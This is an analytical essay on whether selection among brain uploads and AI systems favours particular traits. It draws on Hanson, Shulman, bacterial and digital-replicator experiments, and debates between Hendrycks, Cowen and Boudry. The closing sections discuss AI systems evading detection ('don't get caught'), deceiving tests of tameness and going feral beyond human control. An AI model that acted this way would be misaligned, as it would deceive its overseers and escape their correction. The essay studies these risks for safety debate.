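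The Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, which means their numbers doubled roughly every 16 years. But they started from a tiny base. A commenter on Overcoming Bias calculated that the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), who together number fewer than 3 million, would reach about 100 million in a century if they doubled every 20 years, which would be 1% to 1.5% of the world's population. They would need another century at the same rate to reach 3 billion, and many things could change their birth rates before then.

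In 1994, Hanson thought that selection for fertility was too slow to matter much for ordinary humans, because the world was changing faster than they could adapt. He expected selection to act faster among uploads, because a lineage could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders would finance it. A copy would also start with all of the original's values, whereas children often reject their parents' values.

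### The people who would be copied

At first, this selection would act on differences that already exist between people. As copying drives wages down, the uploads who keep making copies are the capable ones who value life even when it is hard. Hanson expects the dominant values to become those of the few original uploads whose values are most extreme. Lenders would speed this up, since capable people who will work for very little are the most likely to repay a loan.

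Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that get the highest long-term return from everything they spend on copies, skills and leisure. An upload who makes copies because she likes having them around would have many at first, but they would earn poor returns, and her lineage would eventually lose both wealth and numbers. An upload who is too reluctant to copy herself would lose as well. The winning lineages would take time off if it made them more productive, and they would give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

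He also expects attitudes to death to change. A copy might have a small chance of making a fortune but probably run out of money, and its creditors would then evict it from its hardware. Some people would consider that death. Others would consider it no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since they lose only what happened after the copy was made. The second group would take more of these gambles and, on average, profit from them. Parenthood would become less common, because an adult copy can offer a new perspective more cheaply than a child can.

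In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They might work 12 hours of each subjective day, typically running at about 1,000 times human speed, and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger, pain or disease. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work. An upload would make a spur at the start of the day, and the spur would retire or end when the job was done.

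Hanson thinks most uploads would be glad to exist. They would also be unrepresentative, since they would be copied from only 1,000 of eight billion people. So the population could lose most of the variety in human character before anyone designed a mind unlike any human's.

### How long uploads would stay human

Hanson expects engineers to understand brains too poorly to make more than small tweaks. He therefore thinks uploads might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Features that support social interaction, embody standards shared across society, or are common to most mammals, including humans, would last longest because they are the most entrenched.

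Copying alone creates no new designs, and workers who compete heavily for jobs can still have friends and tell jokes. These are good reasons to doubt an immediate departure from human minds. But ignorance about how the brain works is less of a barrier when experimenters can copy their subjects. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that they could test software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes on many copies. Most changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The experimenters could delete those, keep the few that became more productive and start again from them, without learning why the changes worked.

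According to Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), Hanson once expected a much wider search, in which investors might choose among trillions of ways to tweak each upload. Even then, he expected most of the early adaptation to come from strong self-control and less from real changes in preferences. How quickly blind search would find a very different mind depends on how often a random change to a brain improves it, and nobody has data on that.

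"Quickly" also depends on whose time is measured. Hanson expects the era of uploads to last perhaps a year or two by the calendar, which would feel like millennia to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. If uploads stay human-like for that whole era, their descendants will have a long history as recognisable people, but biological humans will wait only about two years before that could change.

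In the 1994 essay, the era ends when somebody builds affordable human-level AI, or when people understand brains well enough to merge copies or split off parts of minds. The kind of outsourcing Bostrom describes might then begin. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, also argued that emulation is not a stable end state. Hanson says in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that he doesn't know what would come next. For the very long run, he predicts only that individuals will again be poor and well adapted to their environment, as most of our ancestors were.

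### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman mainly examines how copies would treat one another. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He argues that such groups would have large economic advantages, mostly because they could delete members without resistance.

People do their best work only some of the time, because they get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism could save a member's state at peak performance. For each short task, it would start a copy from the saved state, then delete it when the task was done to free the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks of up to about an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete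 the rest.

Many people would resist being deleted, but a few willing founders would be enough to supply a competitive market. Some philosophers think survival is a matter of psychological continuity, and someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even a selfish founder has a reason to make her copies loyal to each other. If she cares equally about two copies, her wishes are best fulfilled when each cares about the other as much as about itself.

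Superorganisms would change the unit of selection. In an ordinary lineage of uploads, selection can act between copies, so a copy that comes to care more about its own survival, and spends its earnings on more copies of itself, will spread within the lineage. In a superorganism, that copy is deleted on schedule and replaced from the saved template, so its new desire disappears. Only differences between templates are still heritable. In the terms introduced earlier, the template is the replicator and the whole group is the interactor. Selection can then favour a trait that kills every individual who has it, as it did with worker bees that die defending a hive.

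Competition for hardware would spread the willingness to be deleted. Suppose a superorganism gets three times as much work out of an hour of computing as an upload who refuses deletion. At subsistence wages, the superorganism can afford to pay three times as much for that hour. If it bids the price up to that level, the upload who refuses deletion earns only a third of its rent.

Shulman expects a similar advantage in war. If each of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation, ordinary citizens of the attacking power would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could copy its lost members back onto new hardware, so its leaders might find the attack worthwhile.

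Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, another post on Overcoming Bias, that property rights and contracts could deliver most of these gains without shared values. For example, an upload could agree, before making a copy, that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. He also thinks that keeping values aligned takes a lot of resources. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one template. Values are better integrated in organisms than in families or species, and better integrated in firms than in nations. He concludes that organisations of uploads would be at most somewhat larger than ours.

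Hanson's spurs and Shulman's superorganisms both involve vast numbers of short-lived copies that accept their end. Hanson and Shulman disagree about how large a group can share one set of values. Hanson's comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because no firm can restore its employees to last week's state when their loyalties drift. But a worker who is reset every evening also forgets what they learned that day. Frequently reset workers should therefore do well at short, repetitive tasks and badly at work that takes months to master, so superorganisms might dominate some occupations and be rare in others.

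Large groups of copies could also weaken the Malthusian mechanism. A superorganism that has developed an especially good worker can limit the number of copies, keep the wage above the cost of hardware and spend the profit on further research. Hanson's 1994 essay describes families of uploads doing the same to recover the cost of training. This works only while no rival can do the job nearly as well, since a competitor that copied a slightly worse worker without limit could charge less and take the work.

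### Wages are not wealth

If wages fall to the cost of hardware, not everyone becomes poor. Hanson expects biological humans to earn no wages and live comfortably on their investments. Suppose that, in the earlier example, workers receive half of total output and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive the other half. When copying cuts the wage to a hundredth of its old level, total output and the owners' income both rise a hundredfold. Someone who used to get half their income from property would then have about fifty times their old income, while someone who owned nothing would have 1% of their old wage.

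Hanson therefore advises people to diversify into assets that don't depend on wages. He would also rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them, and use the money to compensate people who lose their livelihoods. Even if this works, he expects the descendants of people who don't want to be copied to become "a rich but marginalized lineage". Property can keep humans out of poverty while their share of wealth and population keeps falling.

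The humans would also have to keep their property. Caplan, in another post on Econlib (2016), thinks humans would stay in charge of business and politics if the artificial minds were psychologically robot-like. If the minds were human-like, he expects them to treat biological humans terribly. Hanson answers that well-integrated groups rarely revolt against each other. Short people don't kill tall people for their money, he argues, because they would wonder which group might be next. He admits that segregated groups such as slaves have often rebelled, so he recommends letting uploads live, trade and lend under the same institutions as everyone else. Those institutions would need to be extremely durable, because uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have to honour a human's thirty-year pension for 30,000 subjective years.

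Uploads can own property as well, but it protects them only if they don't divide it among too many copies. A fund that pays the running costs of 1,000 minds would make a single upload very rich, but after ten doublings its 1,024 copies would have barely enough to live on. Similarly, Bostrom points out that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income, without limiting reproduction, would quickly go bankrupt at any plausible rate of economic growth.

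Keeping uploads rich therefore requires limits on reproduction. A lineage that limits its own copying can stay wealthy, but its share of the population shrinks. Universal limits would stop wages from falling, but Hanson thinks they would take strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance, because people could make copies in secret. He also warns that a temporary ban might make the eventual change more sudden, since computers would keep getting cheaper. Shulman doubts that one country could maintain limits alone. If unrestricted copying lets an economy double every five weeks, the economy of a country that permits it would grow about a thousandfold in the first year.

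## Do fitter types take over in populations we can observe?

Hanson and Shulman both expect the lineages that multiply fastest to make up most of the future population. Nobody can test this on uploads yet, but biologists have watched molecules and bacteria compete, in one experiment for more than 70,000 generations, and computer scientists have done the same with short programs that copy themselves. Fitter types often took over, but in other cases they died out while rare, levelled off at a stable share or never arose, for reasons the basic replicator equation leaves out.

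### The odds against a single newcomer

A new variant usually starts as one individual, which can easily die before it reproduces. Suppose the population has a steady size, so that the average individual leaves one offspring, while the variant leaves $1+s$ on average, with the random scatter of a Poisson distribution. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the variant's lineage never dies out. It dies out only if the lineages of all its offspring do, so

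$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}, \qquad \text{and for small } s, \quad \pi \approx 2s .$$

In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane published an approximation for the chance that a new variant establishes itself, which is about twice its fitness advantage when that advantage is small. A variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance, so it usually vanishes while it is rare. It would have to arise about 35 separate times to have an even chance of establishing itself at least once.

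A lone individual may die out even if it has an enormous advantage. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer experiment with a "soup" of random programs, usually 131,072 of them, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the researchers set no goal. In one set of 1,000 short runs, they added a single hand-written program that could copy itself onto its partner. It faced almost no competition from other replicators, yet replicators took over in only 22% of those runs. About half the time, the added program would be second in its pair, and the first program's code could destroy it.

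The random loss of new variants protects us much less from deliberate releases than from accidents. By Haldane's estimate, a single copy of an upload with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of founding a lasting lineage. If a company launches 100 such copies, the chance that at least one lineage survives is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, and stored backups would raise it further. A single unnoticed copy whose values have drifted in a profitable direction has odds closer to Haldane's.

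### Room for more than one winner

A variant that survives its early days may still not take over. When two types live on the same single resource in constant conditions, ecologists expect one to drive out the other, which they call competitive exclusion. Suppose type A needs 5 units of glucose per litre to maintain its numbers and type B needs only 3. As B multiplies, it lowers the glucose towards 3 units per litre, and A dies out. A might grow faster than B when glucose is plentiful, but that doesn't help it once glucose is scarce. Hanson's uploads compete similarly, since those who will work for the least push wages below what the others will accept.

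One type need not exclude the other if the two live on different resources, or if each does worse as it becomes common. Suppose a type grows 5% faster than its rival when very rare, but loses one percentage point of that edge for every tenth of the population it gains. At half the population it has no edge left. Above half, it grows more slowly than its rival and falls back, so both persist. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* gives a laboratory example in which an advantageous mutation spread quickly through one lineage of bacteria and then levelled off, although no new mutation had appeared to stop it.

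One population in the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* split into two types, although the conditions seem to leave room for only one. The experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations descended from one ancestor. Every morning, the researchers transfer about 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings. The two types are called L and S because they form large and small colonies. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that L grows faster while there is glucose, whereas S survives better afterwards and feeds on acetate, a by-product of growth on glucose.

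The two types coexisted for over 14,000 generations without any single strain replacing both, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. Nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

However, selection continued within each lineage. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that new mutations kept spreading to every member of a lineage while the lineages remained separate. The niches survived, but better-adapted descendants repeatedly replaced their occupants. A permanent niche for human-like minds could work the same way, guaranteeing that someone human-like exists but not that it is us or anyone who shares our values.

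Types coexist in some populations, but in others fitter ones take over. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* describes how *E. coli* evolved after invading the guts of mice. In mice with no resident strain of *E. coli*, the invaders split into new types that persisted for more than 6,000 generations. In mice that already had a resident strain, one variant after another took over the invading population, which also acquired genes from other bacteria.

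Bacteria still far outweigh animals worldwide, even though animals have existed for more than half a billion years. The two mostly use different resources, and animal bodies give bacteria new places to live. So the arrival of more capable organisms isn't necessarily a disaster for simpler ones.

Bacteria have been safe alongside animals partly because animals couldn't redesign themselves to live on whatever bacteria live on. Humans might not be as safe alongside more advanced minds. An intelligent competitor could enter any niche that looked profitable, and humans need land and energy, which have plenty of other uses. Foresight might help the slower type, though. Strains L and S came to divide labour by accident, whereas people could look for work that complements what the newcomers do, or negotiate for it.

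### Improvements that take a long time to arrive

The liquid in Lenski's flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* can't feed on when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that for more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use it, although each went through billions of mutations. One population had the ability by generation 31,500. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that descendants of the first citrate users became dominant in that population and then diversified. After 30 years of the experiment, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

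The wait could be so long because some mutations help only a cell that already carries certain others. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that evolution then depends on history, since a lineage without the earlier mutations gets no benefit from the later one. Suppose a new ability requires two mutations, each useless alone and each occurring once in a billion cell divisions. In ten billion divisions, each mutation will occur about ten times, but both will occur in the same division only about once in a billion billion divisions. A population can therefore go decades without being able to use an abundant source of food.

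Natural selection can't favor a first mutation because it would make a second one useful, but by luck the first is sometimes useful for another reason. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, mention the theory that feathers first evolved to regulate dinosaurs' temperature and only later became useful for flight. Engineers don't have to wait for such luck. Many other bacteria can live on citrate, and a microbiologist who wanted *E. coli* to do so could copy the relevant genes from one of them. The long delay in Lenski's experiment is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers would take to improve a mind they understand. It may be a better guide for uploads, if Hanson is right that engineers would be tweaking brains they barely understand.

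Some fit types may never arise. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with only random programs, replicators emerged and took over in 40% of the long runs. The researchers then tried SUBLEQ, a programming language with a single instruction. No replicator appeared even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. The likely obstacle is length, since the shortest SUBLEQ replicator they managed to write has 60 bytes, and a variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, whereas the first replicators to emerge in the other languages were much shorter.

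The way programs are generated also makes a large difference. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that spots individual replicators before they spread, and counted how many programs they had to test to find one:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

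In the 2024 paper, the team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. The new results weaken that conclusion, because using more instructions was about ten times as effective as letting programs interact. They also show on a small scale how design can help, since someone who knows even roughly what replicators consist of can find one far sooner than a blind search can.

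Interaction was necessary for takeover. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build up new combinations of copied code, replicators still emerged but failed to take over the soup. So a new kind of replicator may appear, even repeatedly, without coming to dominate.

### Losing what the environment supplies

The most complete example of takeover is an RNA experiment that Sotala used as a model for the future of minds. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman described it in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967). They started with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and moved a small sample to a fresh supply of building blocks and copying enzyme 74 times. They cut the time between transfers in stages from 20 minutes to 5, which favoured the strands that finished copying first.

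By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length, less than the 95% in Sotala's account. Because the strands were shorter and the enzyme produced RNA from them 2.6 times as fast, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast as before.

The order in which the RNA changed is more worrying than its final length. It stopped producing infectious virus after the fourth transfer, but the big jump in copying speed came between the eighth and ninth. The strands therefore lost their ability to live outside the test tube before they gained most of their speed. An economy of uploads might similarly lose abilities that use resources every day but are useful only in a rare emergency.

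Designers can guard against this by keeping copies of earlier versions, which RNA can't do. Mills and colleagues froze every sample, so they could multiply any earlier stage again. A firm could do the same with a stored master copy of a whole mind, if somebody remembers what it is for and can afford to run it in an emergency.

Selection for fast copying doesn't always produce shorter replicators. If the mixture contains a chemical that hinders copying, selection favours resistance to it instead. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes one such experiment, in which the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers. In one of the computer experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, successful replicators carried a long stretch of padding in front of the copying code. The computer started running at random points, and starting in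 the middle of the copying code usually caused an error. The padding made such a start less likely, though it also reduced the number of copies.

### Parasites

The shrunken RNA depended entirely on an enzyme that the experimenters added. A strand like that would be a parasite if the enzyme had to come from other RNA in the same mixture. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes such a system, in which the host RNA carries a gene for part of the copying enzyme. Parasitic strands appeared spontaneously. They lack an intact copy of the gene and rely on the host's enzyme.

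Replicators have also evolved in software. In a virtual computer called Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray let descendants of one hand-written replicator compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that mutations produced symbiotic and parasitic programs. Some of the parasites had no copying code and used their neighbours' code instead.

These experiments suggest a limit to how far anything that lives off others can take over. A parasite doesn't have to make its own copying machinery, so it can outbreed its host while hosts are common. As hosts become rare, it has less machinery to exploit. It can therefore coexist with its host or cause both to decline, but it can't permanently replace the host. A mind that prospered by stealing other minds' work would face the same limit, and so would one that relied on institutions it did nothing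 to maintain.

Whether the hosts do well depends a great deal on how the experiment is set up. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators* describes two RNAs, one coding for the copying enzyme and one for a metabolic enzyme. In the main experiment, the researchers diluted the mixture 100-fold instead of 5-fold whenever the RNA became concentrated. Both RNAs kept replicating for 79 rounds, and of the rounds the researchers checked, only 20 to 22 showed parasites. In a control experiment without the stronger dilution, parasites appeared and multiplied excessively.

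The RNA did nothing to bring about this protection. Intelligent hosts could protect themselves by checking what they run and refusing to deal with known cheats. The problem might then be much smaller than it was in Tierra. But intelligent parasites could also study the checks, so foresight doesn't clearly favour either side.

### Speed, robustness and dead ends

A faster replicator can also lose because too many of its copies don't work. Avida is a later system in which programs likewise compete for memory and processor time. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) lists among the findings from Avida that, at high mutation rates, a slow type that tolerates mutations can beat a fast type that doesn't. Wilke and colleagues described this effect in 2001. It is called "survival of the flattest" because, on a graph of fitness against design, the slow type occupies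 a low, flat hill and the fast one a tall, narrow peak.

Suppose a type makes $w$ copies per generation, each copy has $U$ mutations on average, and a fraction $h$ of mutations are fatal. If mutations occur independently, the number of working copies is

$$w\,e^{-Uh}.$$

Suppose the fast type makes three copies of itself and 90% of its mutations are fatal, while the robust type makes two copies and 30% of its mutations are fatal. At an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast type produces more working copies than the robust type (2.74 versus 1.94). At an average of one mutation per copy, it produces fewer (1.22 versus 1.48). The robust type produces more whenever the average is above about 0.68.

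Exact copying would remove this advantage, but deliberate editing could restore it. If uploads constantly altered themselves and their copies, a slower mind that stays sane through most alterations might outcompete a faster one that usually goes insane.

A type's present fitness may also be a poor guide to how far its descendants can improve. Experiments in Avida normally start with a hand-written program, but LaBar and colleagues generated three billion random programs and found 170 that could copy themselves and produce offspring that could too. Over 1,000 generations, most of these more than doubled their fitness, but the researchers called about 3% evolutionarily sterile. In another test, the researchers rewarded programs for performing logical operations. All 58 random replicators of the standard length evolved at least one such ability in at least one of their ten runs. The hand-written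 ancestor did worst, evolving new abilities in only one of its ten runs.

A follow-up study may explain this. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) sorted 75 such replicators by how they copied themselves, and most fell into one of two classes. The class that was better at speeding up its own copying was worse at acquiring new abilities. If minds had a similar trade-off, the lineages that became most numerous early on could be the least able to invent anything later.

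Evolution can even stop. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put small neural networks in a row of 32 cells. Each network had to balance a pole on a cart and died if the pole fell. It could copy itself only into an empty neighbouring cell. After about 300 networks, one arose that never dropped the pole. Its copies soon filled the row, and because nothing died any more, there was never room for another variant, even a better one.

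The result depends on the rule that a newcomer can never evict an occupant, an extreme form of the technology Assadi describes, where defence is much easier than attack. Under that rule, arriving first and staying permanently matters more than being the fittest. Lenski's bacteria, which lose 99% of their population every morning, show the opposite. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have predicted that they would reach their optimum within a few thousand generations, but all twelve populations were still adapting after 61,500, though more slowly. Minds that never age and hold secure property would be more like the networks in the row, unless they chose to change themselves.

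Schmidgall and Hays also show that survival can have little to do with a task's apparent purpose. In their version of the video game *Space Invaders*, an organism died when the game ended. Successful organisms shot every alien but one, then kept dodging the last alien's fire, because killing it would have ended the game.

### Mutation with some foresight

In nearly all these experiments, variation arose without regard to whether it would help. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and revise the competitors in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The researchers gave the model a short manual for the programming language and instructed it to make changes that could improve performance.

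By itself, this limited foresight produced weak warriors. A warrior the model wrote at the first attempt beat, on average, 1.7% of 294 human-written ones. The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of revision and selection against each human warrior separately. Collectively, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones, but the average one beat or tied with only 27.9%. Selection had produced specialists that were good against one opponent and poor against most others.

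The researchers sorted warriors by how much memory they covered and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best of each kind. When they kept only the best warrior overall, performance fell. So even with a model proposing the changes, the search could get stuck on a local peak, and mediocre warriors of unusual kinds were useful starting points for better ones.

In a second experiment, each new warrior had to compete against its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the warriors got better against human-written opponents they had not faced before. Across 96 separate runs from different starting points, their behaviour also became more alike, though the researchers describe the pressure towards similarity as weak and visible only across many runs. The warriors' code stayed as varied as before. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental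 evolution* reports a similar result in viruses, whose history affected their genes but not their traits.

If minds evolved this way, very different founders might have descendants that behave alike but work differently inside. This is relevant to Bostrom's fear that the winners would be unconscious, because selection acts on what a mind does and the resources it needs to run. If conscious and unconscious designs were equal in both, competition wouldn't favour either.

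In Core War, sometimes no warrior was clearly the fittest, because A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. Such cycles were common when each new warrior trained against only its immediate predecessor. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Agents who remember past opponents should therefore fall into these cycles less often than agents who respond only to the latest one, which is one way foresight could make takeover by a single strategy more likely.

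Core War still leaves out most of what intelligent competitors could do. The researchers chose the measure of fitness. They also never updated the old champions, so no warrior could adapt to later ones. Nor could the warriors agree to a truce or change the rules of the game.

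## Are today's AI systems evolving by natural selection?

Companies copy AI systems onto thousands of machines, change them from one version to the next and retire the versions that stop being useful. This seems to meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for evolution, and the writers who disagree most about AI mostly accept that it does. They dispute which traits this selection favours and whether people will stay in charge of it.

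### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition among companies and militaries will select among them. A firm that hands its advertising to an AI will check the work carefully at first. After months without a mistake, it stops checking to save money. Later it gives the system vaguer instructions, access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that delegate less lose business to their competitors.

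He also expects the less scrupulous systems to win. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught" has more options than one whose rule is "never break the law", and the extra options help whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody would notice. Hendrycks calls the traits that spread in this way selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. This definition is so broad that an AI counts as selfish if it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder for people to understand.

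In nature, altruism can evolve between relatives or between partners who return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would make AIs altruistic towards us, because we aren't their relatives and might have little to offer systems that are better than us at everything. He also expects that if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. AIs could also evolve quickly, with several generations in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime.

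The argument about looser rules is incomplete, because extra options can hurt an agent that needs people's trust, though not one that works alone. A bank, for example, might pay more for an agent that can't lie to it, and the stricter agent would then be copied more.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, and Cowen wanted to see a formal model behind such a confident claim, since evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. He thought any model should reflect that, at least early on, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that most people don't try to hire ruthless assistants. He thought it should also reflect that people can use contracts to reward an AI for good work, as they do with human agents,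 and can stop investing in AIs that perform poorly.

A very simple model has room for both views. Suppose ruthless AIs earn more for their owners, who therefore make $1+a$ times as many copies of them per generation as of honest ones. Suppose owners also catch and delete a fraction $d$ of the ruthless copies. The ruthless type gains share only if

$$(1+a)(1-d) > 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad d < \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

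If ruthlessness leads to 10% more copies, owners can keep it from spreading by catching more than one ruthless copy in eleven. If it leads to 50% more, they have to catch more than one in three. Cowen's remarks suggest that this advantage, $a$, is small or even negative while people choose which AIs to copy. In Hendrycks's story, $a$ is large, and the share of ruthless copies caught, $d$, falls as AIs get better at deceiving whoever checks them. Lewontin's conditions can hold in both cases.

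### Breeding tame machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions are minimal, and processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithful copying is and how smoothly fitness varies as a design changes. In textbook cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, and small changes arise regardless of whether they will be useful.

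AI development looks rather different from evolution in the wild, and the difference grows as intelligent agents direct more of the process. Companies borrow each other's innovations, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once.

Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that the test is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them mate, and feral if they escape and decide for themselves. House cats are somewhere in between, since most roam unsupervised. Dogs have competed intensely to breed, but they became tame because people killed dogs that attacked humans or kept those dogs from breeding. Breeders who wanted aggression towards other animals,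 as with pit bulls, got that instead.

Competition doesn't by itself produce selfishness, even when it is intense. Boudry and Friederich draw analogies with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, for example, but an airline whose planes keep crashing will soon lose its passengers. This protection works best when customers notice the harm and suffer from it themselves. It works less well if an AI quietly cheats people other than its owner, because the owner may be happy with the result.

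Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. They think superintelligent AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger to human societies.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral systems. Tierra, the virtual computer where parasitic programs evolved,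 fits the ecosystem scenario, except that it was confined.

The three authors think evolvability could matter more than whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. An evolving AI might therefore become dangerous long before it could outthink us. It could also be dangerous without being hostile, because AI systems and people share resources, and the three authors expect any efficient self-replicator to eventually divert resources that we need.

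They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. Bacteria depend on useful mutations, whereas AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes components a system could acquire, such as adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), parts of other models that someone merges into it, and public code. Like Beren, Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring genes from one another.

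Boudry and Friederich think this kind of sharing makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because natural selection is less effective when lineages mix. According to the PNAS paper, sharing makes AI evolution more alarming. These views are compatible. If every developer copies a rival's best ideas, no single line of models pulls far ahead, but the ideas themselves spread faster. The ideas then become the replicators, and one might spread well because it helps systems evade control.

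### Selecting for ability or for tameness

The PNAS paper argues that domesticated animals are a misleading comparison for AI. Breeders selected for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that this will make the systems more capable and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

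Boudry answered in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. In the version on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points to chess computers. Developers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

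The chess example supports his point that ability needn't bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if a system did try to escape. Companies now pay for systems that write code and deal with people, and those skills would be useful in an escape.

Price's equation can separate the claims. Let $x$ be a system's ability, $y$ its actual tameness and $m$ its tameness as measured by tests. Scale each so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose developers make more copies of systems that are able and test well, so that relative fitness is $w = 1 + ax + bm$. If copying is faithful, average tameness changes each generation by

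$$\Delta \bar y = \mathrm{Cov}(w,y) = a\,r_{xy} + b\,r_{my},$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between ability and actual tameness, and $r_{my}$ is the correlation between test results and actual tameness.

Suppose developers give equal weight to ability and to scores on tests of tameness, and more capable systems tend to be slightly less tame (a correlation of −0.3). The population becomes tamer if test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with actual tameness, but if that correlation is only 0.2, it becomes less tame even as average test scores rise. So even if Boudry is right that companies select for tameness, their systems might not become tamer.

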